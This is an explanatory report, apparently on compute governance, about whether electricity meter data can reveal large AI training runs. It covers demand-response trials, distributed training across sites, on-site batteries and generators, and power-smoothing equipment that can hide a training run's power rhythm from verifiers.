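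When the run resumes on the same chips with the same settings, its cadence should be the same as before. If it resumes on fewer chips but processes the same amount of data in each iteration, each chip has more work to do and the cadence will be slower. When several runs restart together, they compete for storage and can overload a power line, so an operator might restart them one at a time. The site's power draw would then rise in steps.

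A pause would also slow the method that combines evidence from successive five-minute windows. If the method scored the paused site's readings like ordinary inference, three hours of them would cut the accumulated evidence by a factor of about 1,000 on average. After the restart, even a very strong cadence would take four windows to trigger an alarm instead of two. That ten-minute delay hardly matters for a run that lasts weeks.

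### The Phoenix and London trials

Emerald AI has tested its power management software on working clusters in Phoenix and London. At an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Colangelo and colleagues used 256 A100s with a combined rated power of about 100 kW. They ran four mixtures of jobs, in which training and fine-tuning made up 50% to 90% of the work and inference made up the rest. The largest model they trained had 13 billion parameters.

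On 1 and 3 May 2025, the cluster cut its power by 25% for three hours while local electricity demand peaked. It took 15 minutes to reach the lower level and 15 minutes to recover. On 1 May, the software paused some jobs and gave others fewer chips, without power caps. On 3 May, it used both caps and pauses. Total power fell by the same amount on both days, even though these methods affect a training job's cadence differently.

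The London trial ran for five days in December 2025. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 130 kW cluster of 96 Blackwell Ultra chips, a recent Nvidia model, that ran fine-tuning, multimodal training and batch inference. EPRI's *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026) reports that the models included the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. A scheduler chose jobs at random, and in most experiments some jobs started and finished several times an hour.

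The cluster held cuts in power use of 10–40% for two to ten hours, and made one 40% cut in about a minute. It also adjusted its power use every five minutes to follow the carbon intensity of the British grid. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* reports more than 200 simulated grid events and a 30% cut in roughly 30 seconds, but the technical paper reports 22 events, with more than 200 power targets in total, and a 30% cut that took up to 40 seconds.

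Neither trial tested whether anyone could recognize training from the power data. In Phoenix, the researchers measured power at the chips. In London, they had chip readings taken seconds apart and rack meters that reported every 20 seconds or every minute. The rack meters were far too slow for the cadence detector, which needs at least two readings a second.

The clusters were also small and ran many separate jobs, whereas the example run would draw about 350 times as much power as the London cluster and keep all its chips synchronized. The London results do show that the work inside a cluster can change a lot while its total power draw stays steady. In EPRI's charts, individual jobs start and stop throughout the test while the cluster meets its power targets.

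### Is a flexible site more likely to be training?

Training can usually wait longer than inference, so a site that cuts its power on request might be more likely to be training. Simulations by Acun and colleagues give some support for this. They modeled data centers with 1,000 servers that offered to raise or lower their power at the grid operator's request. The sites could vary their power by 18% to 55% of its average, and training sites could offer substantially more than inference sites.

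But the inference sites responded too, mainly by changing how many servers were active. The training sites relied on power caps because their jobs were long and the simulation did not allow pauses. The simulated inference work was batch jobs, which can be easier to delay than answers to waiting users.

A response is therefore weak evidence. Suppose one site in ten hosts a large undeclared training run, and these sites are twice as likely as others to respond to a request. A response would then raise the probability that a site hosts such a run from 10% to only about 18%. Both starting figures are assumptions, and the real difference in response rates could be smaller.

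Mixed workloads further weaken power draw as evidence of a large training run. Li estimates that the Alibaba fleet could save 3.55 MW, about 6% of its power, by immediately stopping all low-priority work, whether training or inference. High-priority training and offline inference accounted for a third of the power used by running jobs. Li did not count that power as immediately available, because the jobs might have to be saved, moved or restarted. A site devoted to one urgent training run might therefore barely cut its power use when asked, while a site with no large run could cut it sharply by pausing batch inference.

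Responses that don't involve computing, such as switching to a battery or generator, also cause false positives. Speed doesn't help identify them, since EPRI compares the London cluster's fastest response to that of an industrial battery. Duration helps slightly more. EPRI says batteries typically last two to four hours, so a ten-hour cut is less likely to come from a battery alone, though a generator could sustain it.

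A site's response would be more useful as evidence if its power draw also had a cadence, or regular rhythm. If the cadence slows when the site cuts its power and recovers afterward, the chips themselves have probably slowed down. If the cadence stays the same while the site buys less electricity, the chips are probably still working at full speed on power from another source. A rhythm caused by cooling or backup equipment would have no obvious reason to slow down with the chips. This reasoning is untested, and it would not rule out AI inference workloads with a regular power cycle, because a power cap might slow them in the same way.

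Some grid programs could make the cadence harder to interpret. In simulations by Acun and colleagues, the grid signals change every two seconds, so a site following them would vary its power almost as quickly as a training run does. Kimpson and colleagues did not test their detector under these conditions.

### Using grid requests to explain changes

Records of grid requests could help a verifier decide which changes in power need investigating. According to EPRI, each request in the London trial specified the size and timing of the reduction and how quickly the power should fall and recover. With the same information from the utility, a verifier could predict the meter readings. If the utility asked the example site for a 25% cut from 5 to 8 p.m., with 15 minutes to recover, the meter should read about 34 MW during those hours and 45 MW again by 8:15.

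A drop in power that matches the utility's request needs no further grid-related explanation. The verifier would want to know more if the site fell to 34 MW on a day without a request, fell to 20 MW when the utility had asked for 34 MW, or settled at 55 MW afterward. Many of these changes would have innocent causes, such as a run ending, equipment failing, or the operator installing more chips. The Alibaba fleet's estimated power rose in steps between the first and last weeks of Li's data, by a total of 39%.

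If cuts are occasional, the verifier could exclude the affected hours. Twenty three-hour cuts take up 60 hours, less than 3% of the example run's 90 days, and the site would use only about 2 GWh during them. This wouldn't work for a site that pauses every day, because the catch-up work raises the power in all the remaining hours.

Request records show when a site had a reason to cut its power, but not which jobs the operator slowed. They also leave out changes the operator makes on its own initiative. In Phoenix, the researchers identified the peak hours themselves by tracking demand on the grid, and a site that follows electricity prices may never receive a request.

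A verifier could compare such a site's load with published prices, but would also need to know the operator's rule for responding to them. The operator could declare that rule in advance, for example by stating the price above which it slows a particular run. The verifier could then work out when the site should have cut its power and investigate any other changes. The meter would also have to take readings at least as often as the rule changes the site's power target. The London cluster's target changed every five minutes when it followed carbon intensity, so a 15-minute reading would have averaged three targets together.

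## What changes when work moves to other sites

An operator with several data centers can also respond to a strained grid by using chips at another site. It might move a whole job, redirect users' requests, or spread a single training run over several sites from the start. The table shows how each option affects the power record for a 45 MW load, assuming the other sites have idle chips.

| What the operator does | What has to travel | Meter at the first site | Meters elsewhere |
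|---|---|---|---|
| Relocates a whole job | The saved training state, once per move | Falls by up to 45 MW | One site rises by about as much |
| Redirects requests | Questions and answers, continuously | Falls as requests go elsewhere | Rise as requests arrive |
| Spreads one run over five sites | Model updates, throughout the run | Steady 9 MW | Steady 9 MW at each |

### Relocating a whole job

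To move a training run, the operator saves a checkpoint, copies it to the other site and restarts the run there. For a model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), a checkpoint would be about 14 terabytes, assuming 14 bytes per parameter. Copying it would take 19 minutes over a connection of 100 gigabits per second (Gbps), but more than six hours at 5 Gbps. The destination also needs the training data, which the operator can copy in advance.

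Spare chips are harder to provide. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, keeping 32,000 chips idle for the example run would cost $64,000 an hour. An operator is more likely to move the run onto chips doing less urgent work. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network that lets the company allocate training, fine-tuning and other AI work among its newest sites as needed. This shows that a large operator can choose where to place jobs, but it is weaker evidence that operators move their largest runs after starting them.

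If the example run moves halfway through, each site's meter records about 48 GWh of it, and the combined total stays near 97 GWh. If the second site's chips were twice as efficient, the second half would use only 24 GWh, so sites with different equipment would need separate rates for converting energy to computation.

A verifier with hourly data from both sites might notice that one site's draw fell by 45 MW just as the other's rose by 45 MW. But if the second site was already full and the run displaced other work there, that site's draw would barely change. The combined draw would then fall by about 45 MW, as if the operator had paused the run instead of the other work.

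### Redirecting users' requests

Redirecting inference requires moving much less data, because a typical request and its answer are only a few kilobytes of text. However, *Spatial LLM Workload Shifting Needs Foresight* points out that a request can go only to a site that has already loaded the model it needs. The operator therefore has to load copies before demand arrives and keep chips available to run them.

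Distance usually adds little to the time users wait for an answer. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fiber, while users of large models often wait seconds for the first words. Operators of other online services have long routed requests to save money or use cleaner electricity, according to *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (2026), which examines when such routing amounts to relocating electricity demand.

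Williams and colleagues tested moving work between two Oracle clusters, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. Each was rated at 60 kW and had 80 H100 chips running the same 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers capped the power of the Ashburn chips and took some out of service, lowering the cluster's power over 15 minutes and holding it down for three hours. Load-balancing software then sent more requests to Chicago, where power rose by 3.1 kW. In Ashburn, the average wait for the first word grew by about 30 milliseconds.

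The paper's introduction describes this as moving 10% of "live" traffic, but a benchmarking tool generated the requests. The test therefore shows that the routing works, but not how real customers' demand would behave. The change in Chicago was also small, about 5% of the cluster's rated power. A verifier watching only the cluster's meter would have had little reason to think work had moved.

Small shifts like this could erase the daily rise and fall in power draw that helps distinguish inference from training. In the artificial profiles described earlier, a 45 MW inference site peaks only about 3 MW higher than a training site. An operator could close that gap by sending some requests to other sites at the busiest hour and accepting extra ones at night. If it served users in opposite time zones and divided the requests evenly between two sites, both might draw nearly constant power all day.

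An operator might redirect inference requests between sites simply to keep its chips busy, which could level each site's load. A verifier who treated a level load as a sign of training would then flag sites that do only inference. Redirecting requests shouldn't produce the rapid, synchronized power swings of training, though, because the servers would still run independently. A fast meter could therefore still help distinguish inference from training after the hourly pattern had disappeared.

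### Spreading one run over several sites

The usual way to spread a training run across sites is synchronous data-parallel training. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of every batch of data. The sites then exchange their results and update their copies together, just as groups of chips do within one building. This requires a fast network, because the sites exchange an update about as large as the model in every iteration.

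Google has trained models across multiple sites for several years. It trained its first Gemini Ultra model this way, according to DCD, a data center news outlet. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes synchronous training of a later family of models on groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* suggests that these data centers were two to four neighboring buildings, and estimates that the run drew 20 to 200 MW, with a central estimate of 40 MW.

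Other companies have linked sites that are much farther apart:

- NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 km apart. For comparison, it had first trained the model at one site with 3,072 chips.
- Microsoft has connected sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the sites will work together on single training jobs, but names no model trained this way.
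- WhiteFibre, a company that rents out computing, sells access to a cluster that spans two data centers 83 km apart, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*.

Limited power is one of the main reasons to split a training run across sites. Microsoft says that the availability of land and electricity made a second, distant site necessary, and *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) describes the same pressure across the industry. But a large run can still fit in one place. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio links hundreds of thousands of chips in many buildings on one campus so that they work as a single machine. Meta used the cluster's first phase to train its Muse models. The 45 MW example run would be small for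 such a campus, so a developer with access to one wouldn't need to split the run to get enough power, but might still do so to use spare chips at several sites.

### A 10 GW run across 23 sites

Epoch AI worked out what a 10 GW distributed training run would require. Its hypothetical cluster is spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km fiber network. Each site is next to an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The cluster's chips, about 3.7 million in total, would perform 5×10^28 operations in 100 days, 500 times as many as in the example run.

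Splitting a training run across sites depends on whether they can exchange updates quickly enough. Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters and batches of 1.1 billion tokens (a token is a short piece of text), with each batch taking about 5 seconds to process. Epoch AI wanted the exchanges to add no more than 5% to the run's length, so each one had to take less than 250 milliseconds.

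At 16 bits per parameter, each update is about 1.15 petabits. A link carrying 6 petabits a second would transmit it in 190 milliseconds. The signal needs another 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km, so the exchange would take about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips did nothing useful while they waited, the 100-day run would finish less than five days late.

Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, including $290 million to install the fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the estimated $90 billion cost of building the data centers, excluding chips.

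The batch size is one of the less certain assumptions, because Epoch AI extrapolated it from research on smaller models. If training worked well only with batches half as large, the sites would have to exchange updates twice as often and would need roughly twice the bandwidth to keep the delay below 5%. The developer would also have to solve practical problems that the analysis leaves open, such as getting permits for the fiber and handling more complicated engineering. For these reasons, Epoch AI expected companies to prefer large single sites and to spread their runs across several only when they couldn't get enough power in one place.

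A developer could also shift a distributed run's work between sites in response to grid conditions. Epoch AI notes that the developer can change how much of each batch a site processes, so a site on a strained grid could do less for a few hours while the others did more. The run's total energy use would hardly change, but each site's power record would depend partly on grid conditions at the other sites.

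### Training with less communication

A developer can use a much slower network if the sites exchange updates less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site starts with the same model and trains its own copy for H steps. It then reports how far its copy has moved from the shared version. If θ is the shared model and θ_m is the copy at site m, the average change across M sites is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m).

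A second optimizer uses Δ to update the shared model, and the sites begin another round. With H = 50, they communicate 50 times less often than in ordinary synchronous training. But they still have to wait for one another at the end of each round.

Google researchers removed that wait in a version called Decoupled DiLoCo (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). They divided the model into 24 fragments and synchronized one at each step, so each fragment was updated every 24 steps. A central program collects each fragment from whichever sites are ready and sends back a merged version. Every site keeps training meanwhile, and a site that falls behind or fails doesn't hold up the rest.

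The training method in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) greatly reduces the network capacity a run needs. In a simulation of eight data centers, it needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for conventional training. The paper also reports training a real 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. Conventional training would have spent most of its time waiting on those connections, because sending one full update at 16 bits per parameter would take 38 seconds even at 5 Gbps. The new method was more than 20 times as fast.

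Training runs done this way are still small compared with the example run. In the team's tests, the method matched the quality of conventional training for models with up to 9 billion parameters. The largest run for which the team reports both model size and amount of data used 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is 3×10^22 operations, about 3,300 times fewer than 10^26. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) noted that researchers had rarely examined quality after fine-tuning, but the Decoupled DiLoCo Team has since reported that its method does not reduce it.

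The network requirements might fall further. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites exchanging updates over long-distance fiber to train a model with only 22,000 parameters on a small task. Sending 5 bits per value was enough, compared with the usual 16, and each site could miss 2% of the rounds with little effect on the result. Missing 10% raised the final error by about 2.4%. Reddy did not establish what a language model would need late in training.

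If a training run could tolerate missed rounds, a site could more easily drop out during a power shortage while the others continued. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested a related arrangement in which extra groups of chips joined and left a run in a simulated day-night cycle. With the same total compute, four permanent groups and up to 12 temporary ones finished in 62% of the usual time, and the model scored about as well. If a site joined only at night, training would fill the hours when inference demand was low, and the site's hourly meter readings might be almost constant.

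### Site-by-site and operator-wide thresholds

Suppose a government audits any site where AI work draws more than 20 MW, a hypothetical threshold. The example run draws 45 MW, so it would trigger an audit if it took place at one site. Split equally across five sites, it would draw 9 MW at each and would not trigger an audit. Each site would use about 19 GWh over the 90 days and perform 2×10^25 operations. Each site's record would correctly show that the site could not have completed the whole run on its own.

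Adding up the operator's sites restores the full 45 MW and 97 GWh. It also removes most of the confusion from relocation, because moving a job between those sites hardly changes the total. But an operator-wide total is much less specific to large training runs. A company drawing 2 GW would use about 4,300 GWh in 90 days, enough for 44 of the example runs, so it would exceed any threshold near 97 GWh whether or not it had trained a large model.

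Lowering the threshold for each site would catch the five 9 MW shares, but also many ordinary data centers. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers a similar step for agreements that exempt small clusters from monitoring. It warns that lowering the size limit for that exemption would make tracking compute more difficult and intrusive. Alternatively, operators could declare which sites contribute to each large run, so that a verifier could add up the power draw of only those sites. The verifier would have to check that the list was complete, for example against chip inventories.

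An operator-wide total also assumes that one operator controls all the sites. In the cluster that Lagonsin describes, QTS provides the two data centers, Zayo provides the fiber between them, WhiteFibre runs the cluster, and WhiteFibre's customers decide what to compute. If the utility bills QTS, adding up accounts by name would combine this cluster's electricity use with that of QTS's other tenants. A total for WhiteFibre would combine the electricity used by all its customers. Neither total isolates the electricity used by the developer, the company that the compute laws regulate.

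A developer that rents from several providers creates the opposite problem, because each provider sees only its own part of the run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that every part could stay below a reporting threshold, and compares this to dividing a large bank deposit into smaller ones. Developers may also use several providers for ordinary reasons, such as when no single provider has enough chips. To find the total, a verifier would need a record linking each provider's electricity use to the same customer and run.

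National borders can divide the record in the same way. If three of the five sites were in the United States and two were in the European Union, American meters would record 58 GWh of the run's electricity use and European meters 39 GWh. At the example's efficiency, these amounts correspond to 6×10^25 and 4×10^25 operations. Both exceed the EU's threshold, but neither reaches the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws. Authorities applying those laws would need power data from abroad to see the total.

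Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish between training spread over several clusters and training that depends on a community of volunteers. An authority may be able to identify a few companies running the clusters and ask for their records, but with volunteers there may be no operator whose total it could measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a more skeptical argument by Mueller, who considers AI compute to be ordinary distributed computing and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. For a run the size of the example, Mueller's argument goes further than the evidence on distributed training supports so far, because the published low-communication tests are thousands of times smaller.

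### Could a common rhythm link the sites?

If the sites train synchronously, their power meters might provide some of the missing evidence. Microsoft explains that all the chips in its linked sites must update the model together, and that a delay in any of them leaves the rest idle. Every site should therefore run iterations at the same rate. Signals cross even Epoch AI's 4,800 km network in 24 milliseconds, a small fraction of a one-second iteration.

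The sites' cadences should also change together. Suppose the example run is spread over five sites, each one-second iteration again includes 0.7 seconds of computing, and one site slows its chips by 25% in response to a grid request. If every site keeps the same share of the work, the other four have to wait, and the cadence falls from 1.0 to 0.81 Hz at all five. Because the chips at those four sites spend more time waiting, the average draw there might fall from 9 MW to about 8.6 MW, even though the grid request didn't apply to them.

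If the developer rebalances the work, the change is smaller. The five sites together lose only 5% of their computing speed, and the cadence falls to about 0.96 Hz everywhere. This drop is smaller than the 0.0625 Hz frequency step of the detector designed by Kimpson and colleagues, so a verifier would need longer samples to measure it. Epoch AI's hypothetical run would also be hard to measure, because an iteration every 5 seconds gives a cadence of about 0.2 Hz, which is below the detector's search range.

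Two sites sharing the same frequency at one moment would be weak evidence of a link. A verifier comparing 100 unrelated training sites would have 4,950 pairs to check, and about 215 of them would share one of the detector's 23 frequency bins by chance, even if the rhythms were spread evenly. Similar chips and software might produce similar rhythms, which would add more false matches. Two unrelated runs would be much less likely to speed up and slow down together many times over several days.

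The meters would need accurate clocks as well as fast readings. The verifier would also have to rule out other causes of a shared rhythm. Power swings at one data center can disturb the voltage nearby, so a second site's meter might pick up some of the first site's rhythm through the grid. Sites on separate grids would avoid this problem, but similar equipment could still react similarly to the same weather or schedule.

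If sites synchronize rarely, their power draw might not share a rhythm. In ordinary DiLoCo, each site runs at its own pace between exchanges, but all sites pause together at the end of each round. With one-second iterations and 50 steps per round, that shared pause would occur about every 50 seconds. In Decoupled DiLoCo, no site waits for the others, so there may be no shared pause. When it was run on two types of chips, the slowest groups were 18% behind the fastest. At that difference, one site might have a cadence of 1.0 Hz and another 0.82 Hz while both trained the same model.

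The chips within each site would still work in step, so a fast meter at each of the five sites might detect training but make the run in the example look like five separate 9 MW runs. If the run made up only a small part of a site's load, the signal there could be hard to find.

These points are inferences from how the training methods work, and they need testing at real facilities. Researchers could use meters with synchronized clocks to record power at both sites of a synchronous run like NVIDIA's, then compare the readings with those from unrelated runs on similar equipment. Repeating the test with Decoupled DiLoCo would show whether its exchanges produce any shared pattern in the sites' power draw.

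## When the utility meter does not show what the chips draw

A battery or generator can lower a site's grid purchases as much as moving work does, while the chips keep drawing the same power. Whether a verifier can tell the difference depends on where along the electrical path it measures power.

### From the grid connection to the chips

Electricity usually reaches a large data center at high or medium voltage, and the utility's meter sits at or near that connection. Transformers lower the voltage, then the power passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries keep the servers running for a few minutes if the grid fails. Power supplies in each rack (a cabinet of servers) convert alternating current to direct current, and small converters beside each chip lower the voltage to about 1 volt. Larger batteries and generators usually connect between the utility meter and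 the UPS. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the converters, storage, cooling and protection equipment along this path all shape the demand that reaches the grid.

Meters along the path therefore record different amounts. The example site uses 45 MW. Latif and colleagues measured a whole server's draw at just under 1 kW per chip. At that rate, the site's 32,000 chips and their servers use about 32 MW. The other 13 MW goes to cooling, network equipment and losses.

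| Position of the meter | What it records | Can a site battery or generator hide the servers' draw? | Can storage in the racks hide their rhythm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection (utility meter) | Electricity the site buys | Yes | Yes |
| After the site's batteries and generators | Everything the site uses, including cooling | No | Yes |
| Input to a rack | One rack's servers and conversion losses | No | Yes |
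| Between a rack's power supply and its servers | Direct current to the servers | No | No |

A verifier that can't install a meter after the batteries and generators could put one on each of them instead, and calculate the site's use:

site's use = grid purchases + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging

The result depends on the accuracy of the meters. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, common accuracy classes for billing meters are 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%. At 0.5%, the error on a 45 MW reading could be 225 kW, about as much as 160 of the example's chips draw.

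Two meters can agree more closely than their accuracy class suggests. On the Caltech campus, readings from two 0.5% class meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02% of the load. A verifier could compare meters this way to look for equipment connected between them, because its draw would appear as a difference in the readings.

### Hours on batteries or generators

Suppose the grid operator asks the example site to buy no electricity for four hours. Batteries would have to supply 180 MWh. If they return 90% of the energy put into them, recharging takes 200 MWh. Recharging evenly over the other 20 hours of the day adds 10 MW, so the utility meter reads zero for four hours and 55 MW for the rest.

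A site that paused its chips would produce almost the same record. With 20% more chips to catch up after a four-hour pause, the site in the earlier example drew 54 MW for the remaining 20 hours. A verifier can barely tell from hourly utility data whether a site's chips stop every day or run continuously. A verifier who took four hours of zero readings as proof that the chips were off could wrongly rule out undeclared work in those hours.

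The monthly total is more reliable because the energy a battery supplies must first pass through the utility meter. If the site used its battery this way every day for 90 days, battery losses would add 1.8 GWh, or about 2%, to the run's apparent energy use, and the verifier would slightly overestimate the computation.

A generator causes a larger error in the opposite direction. If it supplied the site for the same four hours every day, 16 GWh of the run's 97 GWh would not pass through the utility meter. The remaining 81 GWh corresponds to 8.3×10^25 operations, so a run that reached the American threshold would appear to fall below it. A site that always generated half its own power would appear to have done half as much computation as it did, and one that generated all of it might have no utility record.

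A fast meter at the grid connection could sometimes show that the chips were still working. Aligned's 31 MW battery could not power the whole example run. If the example site discharged a battery like it at a constant rate, the site would still buy 14 MW from the grid on average. The training swings of about 13 MW would pass through to the grid, so the utility meter would read about 18 MW while the chips computed and 5 MW while they exchanged results. These swings would be easier to see than without the battery because they would make up most of the reading. This is an inference from how the equipment works, and it fails if the battery also evens out the swings or supplies the whole load.

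UPS batteries can also reduce grid purchases, but only briefly. *Characterisation and Quantification of Data Centre Flexibility for Power System Support* (2025) describes their response as nearly instantaneous and that of cooling systems as more gradual. Supplying the example site for five minutes would take 3.75 MWh.

### More sites with their own power

On-site power is becoming more common partly because grid operators require or encourage it. Since December 2025, Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, has required data centers of 10 MVA or more (roughly 10 MW) to bring generation on site or nearby, according to Song and colleagues. This rule would cover any Irish site large enough for the example run. PJM has planned a faster route to connection for customers that bring their own generation. Depending on where it connects, a generator that is nearby but off site may still supply power through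 the data center's utility meter.

Some rules still discourage on-site power. A British study described in Data Centre Review's *On-site batteries could ease data centre strain on the grid* recommends removing barriers that stop data centers from using batteries and generators to provide grid services. If regulators follow this advice, operators will have more reason to install this equipment and use it often.

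Ember's *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention* concludes that data centers could get more flexibility from on-site generation and storage than from shifting computing work, although the benefit to the grid depends on what operators build and how governments regulate it.

On-site power also makes undeclared computing harder to find. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* estimates that around fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide a 32 MW cluster, and that about half of them rely on their own generation. The paper presents a method to account for grid electricity and leaves off-grid power for later research.

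### Why swings once a second trouble the grid

Operators also use storage to even out changes in power draw that last less than a second. Power grids have natural frequencies at which they tend to oscillate. Small changes in load repeated at one of these frequencies can build up large oscillations, and a training run can produce such changes for weeks.

Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, examined the problem using power readings from a large training job on H100 racks. The team came from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. Most of the variation in the job's power was between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Different parts of the grid respond at different frequencies:

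- Below 1 Hz, whole regions joined by long transmission lines can oscillate against each other.
- Between about 1 and 2.5 Hz, generators in the same plant or in neighboring plants can do so.
- From about 7 Hz to above 100 Hz, the shafts of large turbines can twist back and forth, which may eventually crack them.

A site that generates its own electricity also has a reason to smooth its load, because its turbines are close to the source of the swings and so are exposed to the third risk.

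Choukse and colleagues compare training with an incident in January 2019, when a faulty gas-fired unit in Florida set off oscillations that stopped only after operators took it out of service. The unit's output swung by about 200 MW without causing serious disruption, but the power draw of the synchronized part of a very large training job could swing by much more.

Ko and Zhu simulated the effect in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. They added seven 1 GW data centers to a simplified model of the western North American grid, which carried 60.8 GW in total, and let a fifth of each data center's load fluctuate with training. The frequency at the worst-affected generator then swung by up to 0.2 Hz from peak to peak. Halving the generators' inertia, the tendency of their spinning mass to resist changes in speed, raised the swing to more than 0.4 Hz. Concentrating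 the same 7 GW in three larger data centers also made the oscillations worse.

The swings came mainly from resonance, not low inertia. When Ko and Zhu replaced seven generators with renewable sources, inertia fell further, but the swings were smaller than in the original case because the modified grid no longer had an unstable natural frequency near 1 Hz for the training rhythm to excite. The simulation is better evidence that resonance is a risk than of how large the swings would be, because the original model was already unstable near 1 Hz and the data centers did not smooth their power.

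### What grid operators require

Some grid operators limit how quickly a large load may change. Song and colleagues report a limit of 10 MW a minute at AESO, the grid operator in Alberta, Canada, and up to 60 MW a minute at Energinet in Denmark. The example run would need 4.5 minutes to start or stop under AESO's limit and 45 seconds under Energinet's. Its 13 MW swings take well under a second, so they would break either limit if the operator applied it to every instant, but they could go unnoticed if the operator compared only one-minute averages.

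Choukse and colleagues describe utility specifications that limit fast swings in power. A utility may set a "dynamic range", the largest short-term change it will accept, and separate limits for rising and falling power. It may also restrict how much of the variation falls within a critical frequency band, such as 0.1 to 20 Hz. These limits differ between utilities, so a data center that meets one utility's limits may not meet another's.

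Sentient Energy, a company that sells grid-monitoring equipment, writes that many utilities and grid operators have begun to develop and enforce limits on the frequency and size of these oscillations. It links the trend to the Level 3 alert that NERC issued in May 2026. The company has a commercial interest in such rules, but grid operators in Alberta and Denmark do already restrict rapid changes.

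### Three ways to smooth the power

The simplest remedy is to give the chips extra work when they would otherwise be idle. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* describes a command, "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup", that engineers built to do this with dummy calculations. SemiAnalysis estimates that the wasted electricity at a gigawatt-scale site would cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

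Choukse and colleagues built a more refined version called Firefly. It monitors each chip's activity about every millisecond and runs dummy matrix multiplications when activity drops. Firefly could hold a chip at up to 100% of its rated power and slowed training by less than 5%. But the monitoring took up many ordinary processors, and a fault in the dummy work could crash the training job. A cloud provider would also need its customer's cooperation to use it.

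Newer chips can smooth their own power draw. On NVIDIA's GB200, an operator can limit how fast power rises and falls, and set a floor on power during a job. Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on real chips with an artificial load and a floor at 65% of rated power. They then used the recorded training job to simulate a 90% floor, the highest the chip allows, and found that energy use rose by 10.5%. Because the chips can also briefly exceed their rated power, swings of at least 20% of that rating remain possible. The feature alone therefore could not keep a 100 MW job within a 10 MW dynamic range.

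Storage avoids most of this waste by charging while the chips exchange results and discharging while they compute. In the example run, suppose the site draws 48.9 MW for 0.7 seconds and 35.9 MW for 0.3 seconds of each one-second iteration. To hold grid purchases at 45 MW, the storage supplies 3.9 MW while the chips compute and absorbs 9.1 MW while they exchange results. About 2.7 megajoules, or less than 1 kWh, moves in and out of storage each iteration, compared with the 180 MWh needed to run the site for four hours.

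NVIDIA has built this kind of storage into the rack power supplies of its GB300 system. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* compares the old and new supplies on the same rack while it trains the same language model. With the old supply, the current from the grid side rose and fell with the current to the servers. The new supply removed most of the swings on the grid side and cut peak grid demand by 30%.

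| Remedy | Evidence | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy work (Firefly) | Test on chips | Holds power at up to 100% of the chip's rating | Under 5% slower training, plus wasted energy |
| Power floor on the chip | Simulation using a recorded job | Keeps power above 90% of the chip's rating | 10.5% more energy |
| Storage in the rack | Measurement on one rack | Removes most rapid swings and cuts peak grid demand by 30% | Extra equipment, little wasted energy |

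These racks store little energy. Technology Magazine's *Nvidia GB300 NVL72 Ensures Consistent Data Centre AI Power* puts the storage at 65 joules per chip, although it fills half the volume of the power supply unit. The example run's 2.7 megajoules come to about 85 joules per chip, so storage of this size would absorb roughly three-quarters of the swing. An iteration lasting five seconds would need five times as much storage, so most of its swing would remain. Choukse and colleagues also note that slow swings are harder to filter than fast ones.

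They recommend combining the methods, using storage in the racks for the regular swings and chip or software controls for starting and stopping a job. They say larger sites should also consider big batteries. SemiAnalysis reports that xAI chose Tesla's Megapack batteries for its Colossus site in Memphis.

### How smoothing affects detection

The detector designed by Kimpson and colleagues searches for a training rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, which is entirely within the 0.1 to 20 Hz band that a utility might restrict. An operator who installs storage to satisfy the utility may therefore unintentionally remove the signal that the verifier is looking for. A smooth reading at the utility meter doesn't rule out training, and smoothing equipment isn't evidence that the operator is trying to hide a run.

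Partial smoothing may have little effect on detection. Kimpson and colleagues simulated electrical equipment that suppressed a narrow band of frequencies near the cadence. When it removed half of the signal at the center of that band, the detection rate fell by at most 2 percentage points. When it removed 90–100% of the signal at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, the detector found only 45–63% of runs. They did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load completely, but they acknowledge that such storage would erase the signal at a grid-side meter.

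They propose moving the meter, or adding a second one, between the storage and the chips, where the load still rises and falls. A meter on the storage unit would also work. In the example, the battery would switch between supplying 3.9 MW and absorbing 9.1 MW once a second, so its meter would show the 13 MW swing missing from the utility's readings. Either meter has to be fast enough to record this pattern.

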